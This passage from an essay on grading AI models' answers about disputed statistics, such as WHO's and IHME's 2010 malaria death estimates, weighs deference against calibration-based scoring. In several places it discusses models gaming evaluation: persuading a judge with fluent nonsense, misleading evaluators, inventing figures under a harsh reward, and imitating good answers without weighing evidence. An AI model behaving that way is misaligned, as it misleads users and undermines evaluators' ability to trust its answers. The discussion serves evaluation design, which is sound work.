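Agencies have evidence that a model lacks. Governments send WHO their case counts, and its specialists have worked with the surveys for years. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose an agency's estimates have a typical error of s₁, a model's own estimates have a larger typical error of s₂, and the correlation between their errors is r. If neither is biased, the weight on the model's estimate that gives the smallest typical error is

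(s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

If the agency's typical error is 20%, the model's is 40%, and the errors are independent, the best weight for the model's estimate is 20%. Including it reduces the typical error only from 20% to about 18%. If much of the model's information came from the agency's reports, so that the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, the best weight is zero, and the best policy would be to repeat the agency's number.

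The argument for deference is strong, but it supports using the agency's number, not being certain of it. If an unbiased agency has a typical error of 20%, its 95% range should extend about 40% either side of its estimate, or roughly 400,000 to 900,000 deaths for WHO's malaria estimate. The calculation also depends on values of s₁, s₂ and r that nobody has measured for malaria deaths. And it doesn't show which agency the model should follow when IHME has also pooled a great deal of evidence and estimated 1.24 million deaths.

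In a 2001 paper on how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a layperson can consider: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He put most hope in track records, because laypeople can sometimes check predictions they couldn't have made themselves, such as the date of an eclipse. WHO and IHME both have good credentials and reputations to protect, but their estimates of malaria deaths can't be checked against an event anyone can observe.

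Goldman also argued that extra experts add nothing if they would agree with the first one whether or not he was right. David Coady replied in 2006 that this reasoning fails in general, because opinions can carry weight without being independent. Both points fit into one calculation. Suppose a second agency relies on WHO's data but reviews the figures before using them. It accepts WHO's estimate 95% of the time when the estimate is roughly right and 70% of the time when it is badly wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that WHO is roughly right by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 58%. If it accepted every estimate, its agreement wouldn't change the odds. The weight of a borrowed figure therefore depends on how well the borrower's checks separate good estimates from bad ones.

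Deference scoring is also easy to audit. Anyone can open WHO's report and confirm that it contains the number 655,000, but nobody can look up whether a model was right to assign a 60% chance to more than a million deaths. However, this only confirms what WHO estimated. Naming the source gives the same benefit, because "WHO's 2011 report estimated 655,000" is true and easier for a user to check than the number alone.

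Another advantage of a fixed key is that a model can't argue its way to a better grade. If a person or another model decides whether an answer is reasonable, training will favour whatever convinces that judge, which might be fluent nonsense. Goldman raised a similar concern about debates between experts, where a layperson may mistake a quick reply for a good one. Evans and colleagues want AI developers to be able to present evidence for a disputed statement. This would help evaluators correct mistakes, but it would also give a persuasive system a chance to mislead them.

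This is a good reason to distrust essays as evidence, but it doesn't count against calibration-based scoring on settled questions. Eloquence can't change a death register, and it doesn't affect the score under a proper scoring rule. For disputed questions, an evaluator can decide which probabilities are acceptable before reading any answers. The weakness of fixing them in advance is that even a good argument can't change them.

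The last argument concerns scale. A newspaper columnist who rejects WHO's estimate is one of many commentators, but a popular model gives much the same answer to millions of people. A single mistake in its reasoning, which no specialist has reviewed, could mislead all of them. This is a strong reason for the model to lead with the official guidance when users act directly on an answer, as with the dose of a medicine.

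However, if WHO's figure is wrong, a model that repeats it without comment will mislead just as many people. Some of them will publish the figure, later models will train on those pages, and the number will appear to have more and more support. Giving the official estimate first and the model's doubts second avoids both problems fairly well, because a user who reads only the first line still gets WHO's number, attributed to WHO.

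### The case for calibration

People who use death estimates often need to know how wrong the estimates could be. Suppose a charity planning for malaria wants a figure that the true number of deaths in 2010 had only a 20% chance of exceeding. WHO's interval implies about 750,000, while the pool that weights WHO and IHME equally implies about 1.29 million. A model's answer of "655,000" would not show the charity that its plan depends on which agency it believes.

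Calibration-based scoring can also credit a model for being right when an authority is wrong, provided somebody eventually learns the outcome. The main objection, which no reply fully answers, is that nobody will ever learn the true value of many disputed figures. Even when outcomes are known, an evaluator needs many questions. If a model claims 60% confidence on a set of questions but is right only half the time, an evaluator needs about 190 settled questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The number of malaria deaths in 2010 is a single question with no known outcome. An evaluator can still look for contradictions, such as probabilities that add up to more than 100%, but that check can't show whether 40% or 60% is the better estimate.

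The case for calibration on disputed figures depends on models carrying over habits they learned from questions with known answers. In the experiments with calibration rewards, those habits carried over only partly. Deference does no better on this point, because grading against a WHO answer key measures only agreement with WHO.

Critics could also say that calibration gives cranks an excuse, because a model might decline to rule anything out and give a 30% chance to every theory that experts reject. A proper scoring rule penalizes this wherever the facts are settled. On 100 false claims, a model that says 30% each time gets a total Brier penalty of 9, while one that says 1% gets 0.01. The flat-Earth example is acceptable under Evans and colleagues' rule only because that rule allows any claim with enough caveats.

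When a question is unsettled, it is harder to penalize a model for giving a crank theory too high a probability, but calibration is still a good reason to avoid doing so. If five experts are each right 80% of the time, judge independently and all reject a theory that started at 50%, its probability falls to about 0.1%. An estimate of 30% would then make sense only if the experts were less reliable than assumed or had copied each other, and the evaluator can ask the model for evidence of that. There was some such evidence for adult malaria deaths, but most crank theories have nothing comparable.

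Vagueness is probably a more common fault than crank claims. "Estimates vary, and all figures should be treated with caution" is true of almost any question about deaths. Forethought's penalty for hedges that hide commitments would apply to this answer, but it could also penalize honest doubt if the grader only counted words such as "uncertain". A better test is whether some possible number would count against the answer. A death toll of 400,000 would contradict a range of 600,000 to 1.7 million, but not the statement that estimates vary.

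### Marking the report and the uncertainty separately

An evaluator can give the same answer a reporting mark for whether the model states the authorities' figures correctly and an uncertainty mark for whether its own probabilities are reasonable. Evans and colleagues suggest requiring the model to state the consensus when it dissents, which is a step toward scoring the two separately.

Suppose a model gives this answer about malaria deaths in 2010: "WHO estimated 655,000 in its 2011 report, and IHME estimated 1.24 million. The estimates differ mostly in the number of deaths among people aged five and older. My own 95% range is 550,000 to 1.6 million, with a 55% chance that the number was below a million. A good household survey could change my estimate a lot."

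The evaluator can use the equal-weight pool to grade the range. The evaluator should decide which weights on the two agencies are defensible before grading the 55%. If any weight on WHO from 30% to 70% is acceptable, the pool's probability of fewer than a million deaths runs from about 35% to 72%, and the model gets full credit for any probability in that band.

| Part of the answer | What the evaluator compares it with | Result |
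| --- | --- | --- |
| WHO's estimate of 655,000 | WHO's 2011 report | Reporting: correct |
| IHME's estimate of 1.24 million | IHME's article in The Lancet | Reporting: correct |
| Where the agencies differ | Both agencies' estimates by age | Reporting: correct |
| Range of 550,000 to 1.6 million | Expected interval score under the pool | Uncertainty: about 1,200, close to the best possible |
| 55% chance of fewer than a million | Acceptable band of 35% to 72% | Uncertainty: full credit |

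This answer would count as "not attempted" under SimpleQA Verified's rules, but here it does very well on both reporting and uncertainty. A model that quoted both agencies correctly but claimed to be 95% sure that fewer than 300,000 people died would get full marks for reporting and a terrible mark for uncertainty. One that gave a sensible range but misquoted IHME would do well on uncertainty and badly on reporting. A developer could use the separate marks to see which fault to fix.

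Training needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine the marks. If each mark runs from 0 to 1 and the reward is their average, the model that is sure there were fewer than 300,000 deaths still gets about 0.5 for quoting the agencies. Multiplying the marks would bring its reward close to zero, but it would also give nothing to a model that had a good range and admitted it couldn't remember either agency's figure. That would encourage the model to invent the figures. A partial reporting mark for admitting that it can't remember would reduce that pressure.

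Someone still has to decide which authorities a complete answer must mention. WHO and IHME are easy choices. It is less clear whether an answer about Sierra Leone must include the household survey, or whether a government's own count belongs on the list when that government has a reason to keep it low. The capture that worries Evans and colleagues could happen here, because an evaluator can hide a dispute by leaving one side off the list. Publishing the list with reasons for each entry would at least let outsiders object.

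The acceptable band also comes from the evaluator's judgement. A model inside the band doesn't have to match the evaluator's exact weights, which is an improvement on grading against the pool alone. But a model with strong new evidence for an 85% chance of fewer than a million deaths would lose marks until it lowered its estimate to 72%. Widening the band would protect that model, but it would also protect a model that reached its estimate carelessly.

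Neither mark covers the answer's last sentence, about what a survey could do. An evaluator would have to test that separately by showing the model survey results.

A model could also learn to imitate a good answer without judging the evidence, by quoting two figures on any disputed question and giving the range between them. Evaluators can test for this with disputes in which one side has a clear problem. For example, IHME's estimate of childhood tuberculosis cases for 2013 was well below the number that countries had already notified. A model that weighed the evidence would report that estimate accurately and give it almost no probability, while a model that only imitated good answers would treat it as a serious possibility.
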